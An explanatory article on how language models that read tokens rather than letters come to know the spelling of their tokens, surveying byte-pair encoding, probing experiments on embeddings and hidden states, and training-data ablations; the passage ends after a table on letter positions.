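# How language models learn the spelling of their own tokens, and what that shows about their self-knowledge

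## What does a language model see when it reads a word?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, piece by piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Before any text reaches the model, a separate program cuts it into pieces, most of them longer than a letter and many of them whole words, and replaces each piece with a number. The model works only with these numbers. Even so, large models can list the letters of a common English word almost without error, although for years many of them miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

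How language models come to know any letters at all is a fairly narrow technical question, but it bears on a wider one about self-knowledge. The list of chunks is part of the model, so a model that has worked out which letters its chunks contain has, in a modest sense, learned something about itself. It has learned this from text that people wrote for other purposes. Spelling is convenient for studying this kind of learning because anyone can look up the right answer.

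### Cutting text into tokens

Each chunk is a *token*, the program that cuts the text is the *tokenizer*, and the full list of chunks is the *vocabulary*. In the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-5, number 290 stands for " the" and number 6602 for " token", according to Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026). The text " the token" therefore reaches the model as the pair 290, 6602. The space before each word is part of its token. Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model, and it typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 entries, according to Barolo's *From Tokens to Agents* (2026).

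A vocabulary of whole words is never complete, because people keep coining new words and misspelling old ones. Single letters can spell any word, but they make the text several times longer, and longer sequences take more computation to process. The usual compromise is *byte-pair encoding*, a data-compression method from 1994. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* so that translation software could handle rare words. The method starts with single characters as tokens, counts how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs within words in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats.

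The method is easy to run by hand. In this example, adapted from Sennrich and colleagues, the corpus contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Their version also marks the end of each word, but this one omits the mark to keep the example short. When two pairs tie, the method picks the one that comes first in the corpus.

| Merge | Count | low | lower | newest | widest |
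|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | l o w | l o w e r | n e w e s t | w i d e s t |
| 1. e + s | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w es t | w i d es t |
| 2. es + t | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| 3. l + o | 7 | lo w | lo w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| 4. lo + w | 7 | low | low e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| 5. n + e | 6 | low | low e r | ne w est | w i d est |
| 6. ne + w | 6 | low | low e r | new est | w i d est |
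| 7. new + est | 6 | low | low e r | newest | w i d est |

The corpus uses ten different letters and the procedure made seven merges, so the vocabulary has seventeen tokens. We can number the letters alphabetically from 1 (d) to 10 (w), then the merged tokens in the order they were created: es is 11, est is 12, lo is 13, low is 14, ne is 15, new is 16 and newest is 17.

The seven joining steps are the tokenizer's *merge rules*, and it applies them in the same order to any new text. "Lowest" does not occur in the corpus, so the tokenizer starts by splitting it into l, o, w, e, s, t. Rules 1 and 2 build est, rules 3 and 4 build low, and no other rule applies, giving low + est, or 14, 12. "Newer" becomes new + e + r, or 16, 2, 7. "Newest" becomes the single number 17, which doesn't show that the word shares new (16) with "newer" and est (12) with "lowest".

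The order of the tokenizer's rules also affects how a word is split. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, use the made-up word "abcd" with a space in front as an example. If the rule joining b and c ranks above the rule joining c and d, the word splits into " a" and "bcd". If the ranking is reversed, it splits into " ab" and "cd". Predicting where the tokenizer will split a word therefore requires knowing the ordered list of rules as well as the word's letters.

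### One word, many tokens

The rules match exact strings, so a small change in how a word is written can produce quite different tokens. In the toy example, "newest" is the single token 17, but the typo "newset" becomes new + s + e + t, or 16, 8, 2, 9. If the starting alphabet also included a capital N, "Newest" would become N + e + w + est, because none of the rules that build "new" would apply to it.

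Real tokenizers behave the same way. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, list what the tokenizer of the early GPT models does with one noun:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| "dictionary" with a space in front | one token |
| "dictionary" with no space | d + ictionary |
| "dictionaries" with a space in front | diction + aries |
| "dictionaries" with no space | d + iction + aries |
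| "dicionary" (a typo) | d + icion + ary |

These five strings involve eight different tokens. Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a large sample of English text would contain more than 200 different tokenizations of a long word like this, counting all its forms and misspellings. The estimate is rough, but the order of magnitude is plausible because so many things change how a word is split. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) wrote "strawberry" in sixteen ways, varying only the capitals and the character in front, and GPT-4's tokenizer used 22 distinct tokens to cover them. They also found eleven versions of "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary, differing by a space, a capital or a punctuation mark. Each version has its own number, so whatever a model learns about the spelling of one, it has to learn again for the other ten, or else learn that all eleven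 are the same word.

### From numbers to predictions

The model first looks up each token in a table that has one row per token. The row is a long list of numbers called the token's *embedding*, and it is the same wherever the token appears. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the dimensions for two models that anyone can download. Their vocabulary has 201,088 tokens and each embedding has 2,880 numbers, so each model's table holds about 579 million numbers. The rows start out random, and training adjusts them so that tokens that appear in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", end up with similar rows.

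The embeddings then pass through a stack of *layers*, 36 in the larger of the two models and 24 in the smaller. Each layer takes the list of numbers at every position in the text, mixes in information from other positions, and produces a new list of the same length. The list at one position after a given layer is a *hidden state*. Barolo illustrates the difference between embeddings and hidden states with the word "bank". It has the same embedding in a sentence about a river as in one about a deposit, but by the end its hidden states in the two sentences are very different. An embedding can hold only what is true of a token in every context. That includes its spelling, so researchers who look for spelling inside a model often start with the embeddings, training small classifiers called probes to predict a token's letters from its embedding.

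From the last hidden state the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as a guess at which comes next. Training consists of making these guesses better. For a text whose tokens are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce

L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next at position t. A confident correct guess adds almost nothing to the sum and a confident wrong one adds a lot. (Some older models that feature in spelling research, such as BERT, learn to fill in blanked-out tokens instead, which makes no difference here.)

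Every x in the formula is a token number and contains no letters. A developer could shuffle the numbering of the whole vocabulary before training and get an equally good model, with the rows of its table in a different order.

### What "never directly observed" means

Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022), in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, call a model of this kind *character-blind* because it receives no direct signal about the characters in its input. Google's ByT5 instead reads raw bytes, the units in which computers store text, roughly one per letter in English. Rabe and colleagues keep the tokens but blend into each embedding a second list of numbers computed from the token's first sixteen bytes, so the model receives spelling information with every token. LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news item from October, reports a way to convert existing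 models to bytes with little computation and notes that most language models still don't receive individual letters directly.

So an ordinary model has no table mapping tokens to letters, either as an input or as part of its design. But it still encounters letters. Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters and keeps them in the vocabulary, so letters are themselves tokens. Rare words and typos reach the model partly as single letters, as "newset" did above. People also sometimes put spaces between the letters of a word, and Kaushal and Mahowald mention "t h e" as the sort of string that occurs in training text.

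Itzhak and Levy (2021), who first measured the effect in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, write that models learn the composition of tokens "without ever seeing the characters coupled with the tokens". This is correct about the input format but probably too strong about the text, since a web page explaining that "newest" is spelled n-e-w-e-s-t does put the two side by side. In training, though, such a page is just another sequence of tokens to predict. It is also hard to imagine that anyone has written one for most of the entries in a vocabulary of 200,000, many of which are fragments like "icion".

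*Indirect evidence* means patterns in the training text from which a model can infer a fact that it never receives as an input. It ranges from explicit statements about spelling to weak patterns, such as the sequence 16, 8, 2, 9 repeatedly appearing where one would expect 17.

### Three facts a model could know about itself

A model's knowledge of its tokens involves at least three different facts, so it is not all self-knowledge of one sort.

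Which letters a token contains depends on both English spelling and the tokenizer's vocabulary. The word "newest" would be spelled n-e-w-e-s-t even if nobody had ever built a tokenizer, but token 17 stands for "newest" only because a particular vocabulary assigns that number to that string.

Another question is where the tokenizer cuts a given text. The answer depends on the tokenizer's merge rules and only loosely, if at all, on English, but it is public. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) shows programmers how to run the company's open-source tokenizer on their own machines. Its example is "tiktoken is great!", which one of the tokenizer's vocabularies divides into "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Many models also share a tokenizer. Both gpt-oss models use the same one, which OpenAI built by adding chat-formatting tokens to the tokenizer for GPT-4o and o4-mini.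 Anybody with a laptop can find out how a sentence would be divided for all of these models, and can be more certain of the result than the models are.

The tokenizer alone does not determine how often a model answers questions about letters correctly. Google's PaLM came in three sizes that shared one vocabulary. Liu and colleagues asked each to spell fairly common English words, those ranked between the top 1% and the top 10% by frequency. The model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 62% right, the one with 62 billion got 98%, and the one with 540 billion got 99%. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, found a spread almost as wide among four models of roughly 7 billion parameters. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens without a mistake, and Amber-6.7B only 58.86%. However, each model had to spell tokens from its own vocabulary,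 so the test was not equally hard for all of them, which makes the PaLM figures cleaner evidence.

Accuracy also differs from the other two facts in timing. The merge rules exist before training starts, and the training text can easily include documentation about a tokenizer that earlier models already use. A model's score on spelling questions does not exist until someone has trained the model and tested it, so the text it first learned from can describe only how earlier models did. If the model then describes its own accuracy correctly, the description must come from a lucky extrapolation from older models, some later round of training, or conceivably introspection, meaning a report that depends on the model's own internal state.

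### Why spelling needs explaining

To spell a word, a model has to convert the word's token numbers into the token numbers for its letters. For "newest" in the toy vocabulary, this means turning 17 into 5, 2, 10, 2, 8, 9. Nothing in the number 17 indicates that sequence, and a different corpus would have given the word a different number or split it in two. Itzhak and Levy infer from this that a model working on such symbols "should be oblivious" to how they are spelled.

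The usual account of what embeddings learn doesn't at first seem to explain how a model could learn spelling, either. Tokens get similar embeddings when they appear in similar contexts, and those contexts mostly reflect meaning. "Cat" and "dog" appear in similar contexts but have no letters in common, while "cat" and "cap" share two of their three letters but seldom appear in similar contexts. Kaushal and Mahowald point out that there is no prior reason for "dog" to be spelled D-O-G.

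Yet PaLM's largest version spelled English words, from common to very rare, with about 99% accuracy or better after seeing only twenty examples in its prompt. Liu and colleagues called this the "spelling miracle". They also found that ByT5 models, which read text as bytes, spelled English about as well with less than a hundredth of PaLM's parameters, though only after training on a thousand or more spelling examples. Token sequences evidently contain enough information to recover the letters, but a model seems to need a lot of capacity or a lot of text to extract it.

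## Do models know how their tokens are spelled, and where is that knowledge held?

Researchers can test whether a model has learned a token's spelling by asking the model to spell it or by searching the model's internal numbers for the letters. The earliest studies used the second method. One model they examined, RoBERTa, only fills in blanked-out words, so it could not have followed an instruction to spell anything.

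### Reading letters out of embeddings

Researchers usually look for spelling information in embeddings by training a probe, a separate model that predicts a token's letters from its embedding. They take the embeddings from a finished model and keep them frozen while the probe trains on thousands of them, each paired with the correct letters. They then test the probe on tokens that were not in its training set. If it does better than chance, tokens with similar spellings must have something in common in their embeddings.

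A flexible probe can also gain some of its score in ways unrelated to the model, such as by learning that English words often end in "ing". Researchers therefore run a control in which they replace each embedding with a list of random numbers. Each list still identifies its token uniquely but bears no relation to the token's letters. The probe can still memorise its training tokens and learn which letters are common, but it can't use a new token's list to work out how that token is spelled. If the probe scores higher with the real embeddings, the difference must come from the model's training.

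The probe that Itzhak and Levy built, SpellingBee, writes out a token's whole spelling. It is itself a little language model that works in letters. Given the embedding e of the token "cats", it estimates the first letter, then the second letter given the first, and so on, so that the probability of the correct spelling is

P(c, a, t, s | e) = P(c | e) · P(a | e, c) · P(t | e, c, a) · P(s | e, c, a, t).

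Itzhak and Levy trained SpellingBee on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary, tested it on 1,000 others, and counted a token as correct only if every letter was right. They averaged the results over ten random splits of the vocabulary:

| Model | All training tokens | Related words removed | Random embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base | 27.3% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 31.8% | 17.7% | 0.0% |
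| GPT-2 Medium | 32.9% | 16.5% | 0.0% |
| AraBERT-Large (Arabic) | 40.9% | 19.5% | 0.0% |

The middle column of scores accounts for an obvious shortcut. A probe trained on "dog" can spell "dogs" by adding an s, because the two embeddings are similar. So for each test token, Itzhak and Levy removed from the training data the twenty tokens with the most similar embeddings, along with any token that shared its dictionary form. The scores fell to about half, while the control still spelled nothing. The drop suggests that much of the original success came from copying the spellings of related tokens.

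About one token in six remains. This result is stronger than it may sound, because exact spelling requires every letter to be right. A probe that got each letter right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would spell only 33% of five-letter tokens correctly.

A low score is also weak evidence that the spelling is missing. Itzhak and Levy ran the same test on CharacterBERT, a model that computes its word embeddings directly from the characters. With related words removed, SpellingBee recovered only 12.9% of CharacterBERT's words, against 9.9% for RoBERTa-Base on a comparable set of whole words. When they instead trained a set of embeddings solely for spelling, a new probe spelled 93.5% of unseen tokens. SpellingBee's success evidently depends on how conveniently the embeddings encode the letters, so its scores are better read as a minimum for how much spelling information the embeddings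 contain.

### Does the token contain an e?

Kaushal and Mahowald gave their probes an easier task. They trained 26 probes, one for each letter, to predict whether that letter occurs anywhere in a token. Half the tokens in each test contained the letter. They kept tokens with the same dictionary form together in either the training set or the test set, so a probe couldn't get "dogs" right just because it had trained on "dog".

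They reported F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed and wrongly detected letters. Guessing scores about 50. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, averaged 93.7 over the alphabet, compared with 48.4 for random embeddings. GloVe, an older set of word embeddings based only on which words occur together, scored 67.6.

Others have since cited the GPT-J figure, including the forum post *The “spelling miracle”*, which gives it as about 94% accuracy. This is probably too high. Sato and Sasano write that the 2022 results hold only for the letter z, and that the scores are lower when all letters are included.

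Kaushal and Mahowald's own discussion supports this. They report scores between 83 and 86 for U, A, O and E, and name only J, W, X, Q and Z as scoring over 93. In the forum post *Linear encoding of character level information in GPT-J*, two researchers who sign as MW and JB read the chart of individual letters as running from about 83 to 94. If four letters score at most 86 and the other 22 at most 94, the average cannot exceed 92.8, so 93.7 could be the score for a rare, easy letter such as Z but not the average for the whole alphabet.

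The test also had a problem that a corrected average would not fix. Long tokens are more likely than short ones to contain any given letter. If one letter in eight is an e and the e's fall at random, a three-letter token contains an e 33% of the time and a ten-letter token 74% of the time. Embeddings carry information about length, partly because short words are often common function words such as "of" and "the", while long words tend to be rarer and more specific. A probe could therefore do better than guessing by predicting "yes" for long tokens and "no" for short ones, without any information about which letters they contain.

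Sato and Sasano removed this shortcut by choosing the tokens with the letter and the tokens without it so that both groups had the same mix of lengths. They also ran the test without this matching:

| Model | F1 reported in 2022 | Accuracy, lengths not matched | Accuracy, lengths matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.7 | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-2 | 84.3 | 79.4% | 75.5% |
| BERT (uncased) | 77.5 | 69.1% | 67.1% |

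Length accounts for two to four points of the drop from the 2022 figures. The rest is harder to divide among causes, because Sato and Sasano trained their own probes and used a different measure, which gives common letters more weight. The basic finding still holds. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-J's embeddings carry a good deal of information about which letters a token contains, and BERT's carry some.

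Probes do better on short tokens. For a small model that Sato and Sasano trained, the probes were right 80.4% of the time on tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% on tokens of seven or more. The result depends heavily on which tokens are in the test, so no single percentage should be taken as the amount a model has learned.

GPT-2, BERT and GPT-J are also small and old by today's standards. These experiments established that embeddings contain information about spelling, but the exact scores are weak evidence about current models.

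### Can the model use what the probe finds?

The SpellingBee probe learned to turn embeddings into letters by training on 32,000 solved examples. That ability is in the probe, not in the model that supplied the embeddings. The probe's success shows that the embeddings contain information about spelling, but it doesn't show whether the model can use that information, let alone state it.

MW and JB's probes of GPT-J identified which letters a token contained about as well as the 2022 probes did. But when they gave GPT-J two worked examples and then asked questions such as whether " peace" contains a g, it answered "yes" to almost all of them and did little better than guessing. It could often spell the same words correctly when asked to. They suggest that writing out the letters helps because the model can work in several steps, whereas it has to produce a yes-or-no answer in one.

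They got better results with first letters. Given two examples, GPT-J correctly named the first letter of about 96.7% of tokens, which let them test whether the model relies on the same information as the probe. Each probe is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in an embedding, so its weights define a direction. Tokens that begin with p tend to lie further along the p direction than other tokens. Picking the letter whose direction best matched a token's embedding gave the right first letter 98.7% of the time.

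MW and JB then edited the embeddings of 100 tokens. For each token, they chose three wrong letters at random and, in separate trials, added a small multiple of each letter's direction to the token's embedding. In 94% of the 300 trials, GPT-J then gave the added letter as the token's first letter. The figure rose to 98% when they corrected for differences in the directions' lengths. The edited tokens often kept their meaning. After one edit, GPT-J gave S as the first letter of " neighbour" but still defined the word as a person who lives nearby.

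This is much stronger evidence than a probe score, because changing the information changed the answer predictably. But the result depended on the size of the edit. An edit half as large almost never worked, and one twice as large nearly always changed the letter but tended to ruin the definition.

Deleting a letter was harder than adding one. When MW and JB removed the part of each embedding along the correct first letter's direction, GPT-J still named that letter for about 94.5% of tokens. They had to push the embeddings far in the opposite direction before it regularly failed, and for a few tokens, including " contact", it never did. GPT-J evidently uses the probe's direction, but the first letter must also be available in some other form.

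Another way to test whether spelling is useful is to give a model more of it. Itzhak and Levy trained a set of embeddings to spell and used them as the starting point for a new RoBERTa-Large. Within 1,000 training steps, the new model predicted text no better than one that started from random embeddings. They suggest that ordinary training may already teach the model all the spelling it needs for its task.

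Rabe and colleagues, who supply spelling information with every token, report consistent gains across model sizes and standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection with spelling. Their results could differ from Itzhak and Levy's because Itzhak and Levy provided the letters only once, so later training could overwrite them, while Rabe and colleagues' models keep receiving them. If this is the reason, ordinary training leaves out some useful spelling information.

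### Asking models to spell

Testing a model's spelling directly avoids the question of which system has the skill. Liu and colleagues built such a test, WikiSpell, in which the model receives a word from Wiktionary and has to write it out with spaces between the letters. Unlike SpellingBee, which can test only single tokens from one model's vocabulary, WikiSpell includes words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. Its words range from the most common to those that never occur in a large sample of web text.

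The large PaLM models did so well on this test that Liu and colleagues called the result a miracle, but smaller models had trouble with the most common words. T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, correctly spelled 66% of the most common 1% of English words, slightly below its score for moderately common ones. The gap was wider in the smallest T5 model, at 14% against about 30%. People find common words easier to spell. T5 may not because 87% of the words in the top group are single tokens for it, while rarer words are usually split into several short pieces.

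Liu and colleagues had extracted spellings from T5 by training only the part of the model that writes the answer and keeping the part that reads the input fixed. When they trained the whole model on spelling examples, T5-XXL's score rose from 65% to 90% on the rarest words, but only from 66% to 68% on the most common ones. They think this is because pieces of rare words recur in the training examples, so the model can memorise how each piece is spelled, while a common word that is its own token appears in the test but not in the training examples. Teaching the model to spell some tokens therefore did very little to help it spell others.

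The largest version of PaLM, trained mostly on English text, spelled 96% to 99% of words correctly in Chinese, Finnish, Korean and Russian, but only 89% in Arabic and 63% in Thai. Models that read text as bytes scored about 99% in all of these languages. PaLM's difficulty with Thai therefore comes from how the text is split into tokens, or from how little Thai it saw in training, and not from Thai spelling itself.

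GPT-3 was less reliable than PaLM. *The “spelling miracle”* reports that it spelled roughly 85% of tokens correctly in a test that covered about 60% of its vocabulary and included one worked example in the prompt. Its misspellings tended to have the right beginnings and endings, and many sounded right, such as N-I-C-K-S-O-N for " Nixon". A model that had only stored a list of spellings would be unlikely to make that mistake, so sound seems to play some part in how GPT-3 spells.

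Very small models are hard to test this way because they can't reliably follow a prompt. In *Beyond the Spelling Miracle*, Ciaccio, Sartor and colleagues (2025) therefore briefly fine-tuned four models from the open Pythia family on questions of the form "Is *dr* inside *drink*?", just enough to teach the format. The training questions covered only 200 words, none of which began with a, h, o or v. The test had more than 1.2 million questions. The researchers set aside cases where the string was one of the word's own tokens, since a model can answer those by matching tokens without any knowledge of letters.

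Overall F1 rose with size, from 62 for the model with 70 million parameters to 83 for the one with 1 billion. The position of the string mattered at least as much. These are the 1-billion-parameter model's scores on simple words, meaning words without prefixes or suffixes:

| String | Start of word | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter | 97 | 77 | 79 |
| Three letters | 96 | 79 | 88 |
| Six letters | 98 | 87 | 96 |

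The model was almost always right about how a word starts but much less reliable on single letters further in. It did better on strings that have their own meaning. In words built with prefixes or suffixes, it scored 91 on the prefixes, suffixes and roots, compared with 81 on other strings.

The models' letter knowledge must have come from their original training on text, not from the extra training. Ciaccio and colleagues gave the same extra training to versions of each model with random weights, and these did no better than a program that always gives the same answer. The models with their original weights also did nearly as well on word beginnings with a, h, o and v, which the extra training had left out, as on the others.

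Snapshots from that original training show that all four models began to improve somewhere between 64 million and 1 billion tokens of text, a tiny fraction of the total. They learned word endings first, especially suffixes such as "ly". The larger models later became better at beginnings than at endings, but the smallest one never did.

### From token to letters, layer by layer

Hiraoka and Inui combined the two approaches. They had four models of about 7 billion parameters spell out tokens, and used probes to track the letters through the layers during the spelling. They tested only single tokens of five or more lowercase letters, so that no model could spell a word by joining smaller pieces. LLaMA3-8B's vocabulary had 19,724 of these, including fragments such as "somew" and "immedi".

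They first looked at the models' answers to prompts that gave three worked examples, "hello", "world" and "orange", and then a new token to spell. The share of tokens spelled without a mistake varied widely between the four models, but all of them got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell for later letters, but even the weakest model was still above 70% on the fifth.

Next they looked for those letters in the embeddings, with a separate probe for each of the first five positions. For the three models with large vocabularies (LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B), the probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time. The probes did worse at every later position, and the gap between their accuracy and the model's own spelling accuracy kept widening. In Amber, the probes had trouble identifying even the first letter.

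To find where the later letters come from, Hiraoka and Inui probed the hidden states at every layer. For the third letter of "token", they gave the model the prompt up to "t o" and probed the hidden state at the "o", where the model has to predict the "k". In LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the probes could partly read the letters in the early layers, did worse in the middle, and then improved sharply at a layer Hiraoka and Inui call the *breakthrough*. This layer is about 45% of the way through LLaMA3-8B and somewhat later in Gemma-7B. Near the final layer, the probes could read letters at all five positions almost perfectly. Amber showed the same rise in a weaker form.

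They also measured *attention*, the mechanism by which a layer mixes in information from other positions in the text. In three of the four models, with Amber again the exception, the breakthrough layer drew on the token being spelled more than any other layer did. This suggests a fairly simple account in which the model attends to the original token around its middle layers and retrieves the next letter.

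To test cause and effect, researchers switched off the 100 most influential neurons (small units inside a layer) for each letter position in LLaMA3-8B. Accuracy fell modestly when they switched off the neurons for the first or second letter, and much more when they switched off those for the third letter or beyond.

A model that is about to write the letter k must encode that letter in its last hidden state, because it computes its prediction from that state. We should therefore expect nearly perfect readings of the letters in the last layers of any model that spells well. The more informative result is that the letters become readable only in the late layers.

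The comparison with the embeddings is also a little unfair. A probe on the embedding has to predict the third letter of "token" from the embedding alone. The hidden state at the "o" also reflects the letters t and o, and English spelling limits what can follow them. Some of the spelling that the layers appear to recover may therefore be guessed from the earlier letters. Hiraoka and Inui make the related suggestion that the final layers may behave more like a language model that works in letters.

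### In the embedding or in the layers?

Hiraoka and Inui titled one section of their paper "Embeddings do not Know Characters". This overstates their evidence, because they could predict a token's first letter from three models' embeddings more than 80% of the time. It also seems to contradict the earlier probes, which recovered many letters from embeddings.

Most of the contradiction disappears once we separate which letters a token contains from where they appear in it. "Least", "slate", "stale", "steal" and "tales" contain the same five letters, so Kaushal and Mahowald's 26 questions have identical answers for all of them. Even if a model's embeddings contained enough information to answer those questions perfectly, the model could still be unable to tell the five spellings apart. The answers also don't show how many times a letter occurs, which a model needs to know to count the r's in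 "strawberry".

Embeddings seem to hold something between an unordered collection of letters and a full spelling. When MW and JB removed the first-letter direction from GPT-J's embeddings, a different letter became the best match for about a quarter of the tokens. Two times out of three, the new letter came from elsewhere in the same token, most often the second position, with later letters progressively less likely. If embeddings represent earlier letters more strongly than later ones, a probe should find the first letter easily and the fifth with difficulty, and still do fairly well when order doesn't matter, which is roughly what the different experiments found.

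Letters that are hard to read from an embedding may still be stored elsewhere in the model. Each embedding identifies its token, so the layers above could act as a spelling dictionary, taking the embedding for "token" and producing t, o, k, e and n in turn. A model that relied only on this dictionary could spell perfectly even if its embeddings were random numbers, and a probe on those embeddings would find no spelling information. Amber is closer to this case than the other three models, since its embeddings reveal little about spelling but it still spells more than half its tokens. The other three appear to store some of the spelling in their embeddings and the rest in the weights of their layers.

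### What the question adds

If the layers supply part of the spelling information, the amount a probe finds in the hidden states should depend on whether the prompt includes a question about spelling. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Character Information in Language Models*, using 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They first put each word into a statement such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." The models read from left to right, so the hidden states at "cat" reflect only that word and the two before it, and a probe there measures the spelling information that comes with the word itself. They then gave the models questions such as "What is the last letter of 'cat'?" and trained a probe on the hidden state from which the model has to answer.

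They also had to deal with shortcuts like the length problem that Sato and Sasano found. They worked out how well each answer could be predicted from simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains, and counted only accuracy above that baseline. When they removed the question, about half of the last-letter information at the end of the prompt seemed to remain by the usual standard, but none remained above the baseline.

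In the sentence without a question, the word's own tokens carried information about its first, last and most frequent letters in all 16 models. About 70% of this information was already in the embeddings. The amount did not reliably increase with model size.

Acharya and colleagues' probes read the last letter surprisingly well, given how poorly Hiraoka and Inui's probes read later positions. But Hiraoka and Inui counted from the left, and the fifth letter of a long token is somewhere in its middle. Ciaccio and colleagues likewise found that their larger models had more trouble with the middles of words than with the ends. Acharya and colleagues' test may also have been easier, because the training and test sets had different words but could share tokens. A probe that has learned that a certain final token goes with the letter g can give the right answer for a new word ending in that token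 without reading any spelling from it. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this and say that splitting the data by token would settle the question.

Asking the question added new information at the position where the model answers, mainly in the second half of the layers, and larger models had more of it. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the probe for the last letter beat the floor by 25.7 points at the answer position and 30.7 points at the word, but in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 it did so by 43.4 points at the answer position and 34.4 at the word.

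About 70% of the gain for the last letter appeared only when the prompt asked for the last letter, and asking about some other property of the word's letters added very little. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the layers are working out the answer, combining information from several tokens, or putting information they already had into a form that a simple probe can read.

The work of Acharya and colleagues helps explain why larger models spell so much better even though their embeddings do not seem to hold much more information about letters. In the smallest models, the probe identified the last letter correctly about 42 percentage points more often than the model did when asked. In the largest, the difference was about one point. Acharya and colleagues caution against reading this as a steady trend, because the probe was already close to 100% accuracy in the largest models and could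 hardly score higher. The probe also learned from hundreds of solved examples, while the model was given three. Even so, a small model can evidently encode a letter in a form that a probe can read and still give the wrong answer when asked for it.

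## What evidence do models learn spelling from?

Most entries in a model's vocabulary probably never appear next to their own spelling in the training text, so the model has to infer their letters from patterns in how tokens follow one another. To find out which patterns matter, Sato and Sasano removed several of them from the text one at a time, each time training a new model on what was left and probing its embeddings for letters.

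The main model, nanoGPT, is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers and 768 numbers in each embedding. Training it on about 13 billion tokens of English web text took 24 hours on a single graphics processor. After training on normal text, yes-or-no probes for individual letters scored 66.7%, where guessing would score 50%. The probes had already reached 61.4% at the first of five checkpoints, so the model learned much of this information early.

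Sato and Sasano then trained the same model on two scrambled versions of the text. In one, they assigned each vocabulary item a random string and used it wherever the item occurred, so "she" always became "wij". In the other, they replaced every letter at random each time, so "she" became "xwe" in one place and "dmj" in another. They also trained models that used whole words as tokens.

| Training text | Example | Byte-pair tokens | Whole words |
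|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | she dreams she is dreaming | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| A fixed random string for each item | wij gkaswd wij dj qwdmfans | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Random letters every time | xwe kmdaws dmj ie dkjsrumez | 58.2% | 50.0% |

With whole words as tokens, the probes scored 61.2% on normal text but did no better than chance on the scrambled texts. The substituted text keeps the original sentence structure but has no connection between a word's letters and its use. "Dreams" and "dreaming" are related in meaning and share five letters, while "gkaswd" and "qwdmfans" share letters only by accident. The extra 11 points on normal text must come from connections between spelling and use.

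The way a tokenizer cuts words also gives models evidence about spelling. Random letters have no spelling rules, grammar or meaning, so Sato and Sasano expected the probes to score about 50% on them. The probes scored 58.2% with byte-pair tokens but 50.0% with the whole-word model on the same text, so the difference must come from how the tokenizer cuts words.

The substituted text has more structure than the random letters, so its lower score is odd, and the paper does not explain it. One likely reason is that the two texts produce different vocabularies. Random letters rarely repeat a long string, so byte-pair encoding can build only short tokens from them, and probes do better on short tokens. In the substituted text, a common word is always the same string, so it becomes one long token that the tokenizer never splits. If this is right, the two tests were not equally hard, and the gap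 between their scores is poor evidence about which clues are stronger.

### Where the tokenizer cuts

The two ways of splitting Sato and Sasano's made-up word "abcd" show how the cuts can carry information about letters. These are the steps, with an underscore standing for the space in front:

| Step | If b + c outranks c + d | If c + d outranks b + c |
|---|---|---|
| Start | _ a b c d | _ a b c d |
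| Join the space and a | _a b c d | _a b c d |
| Join the higher-ranking pair | _a bc d | _a b cd |
| Join what remains | _a bcd | _ab cd |

(In the left-hand case, the tokenizer could also have joined "_a" and "bc" at the end, but in this example the rule for "bc" and "d" ranks higher.)

Whether "_ab" can come before "cd" depends on how b + c ranks against c + d, not on the letter a, so the same condition applies to "_eb" and "_ob". Tokens that end in the same letter therefore tend to be followed by the same tokens, and training gives similar embeddings to tokens that appear in similar contexts.

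The effect is strongest for the highest-ranking rules. In the toy tokenizer built from "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest", the first rule joins e and s, so inside a word, a token ending in e never comes right before one beginning with s.

To test the effect of merge rules without any help from English, Sato and Sasano designed a tokenizer by hand. Its vocabulary contained every string of one to three lowercase letters, with and without a leading space, for a total of 2 × (26 + 26² + 26³) = 36,556 tokens. They shuffled the merge rules for strings of each length, tokenized the random-letter text and trained nanoGPT on the result. The probes scored 62.4%. The researchers then replaced each token with a random one of the same length, leaving the spaces where they were. This destroyed any connection between neighbouring tokens, and the score fell to 50.1%.

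The probes' accuracy also depended on where in the token the letter was:

| Token | First letter | Second letter | Third letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a space in front | 49.8% | 54.4% | 90.6% |
| Without a space | 73.8% | 61.2% | 72.5% |

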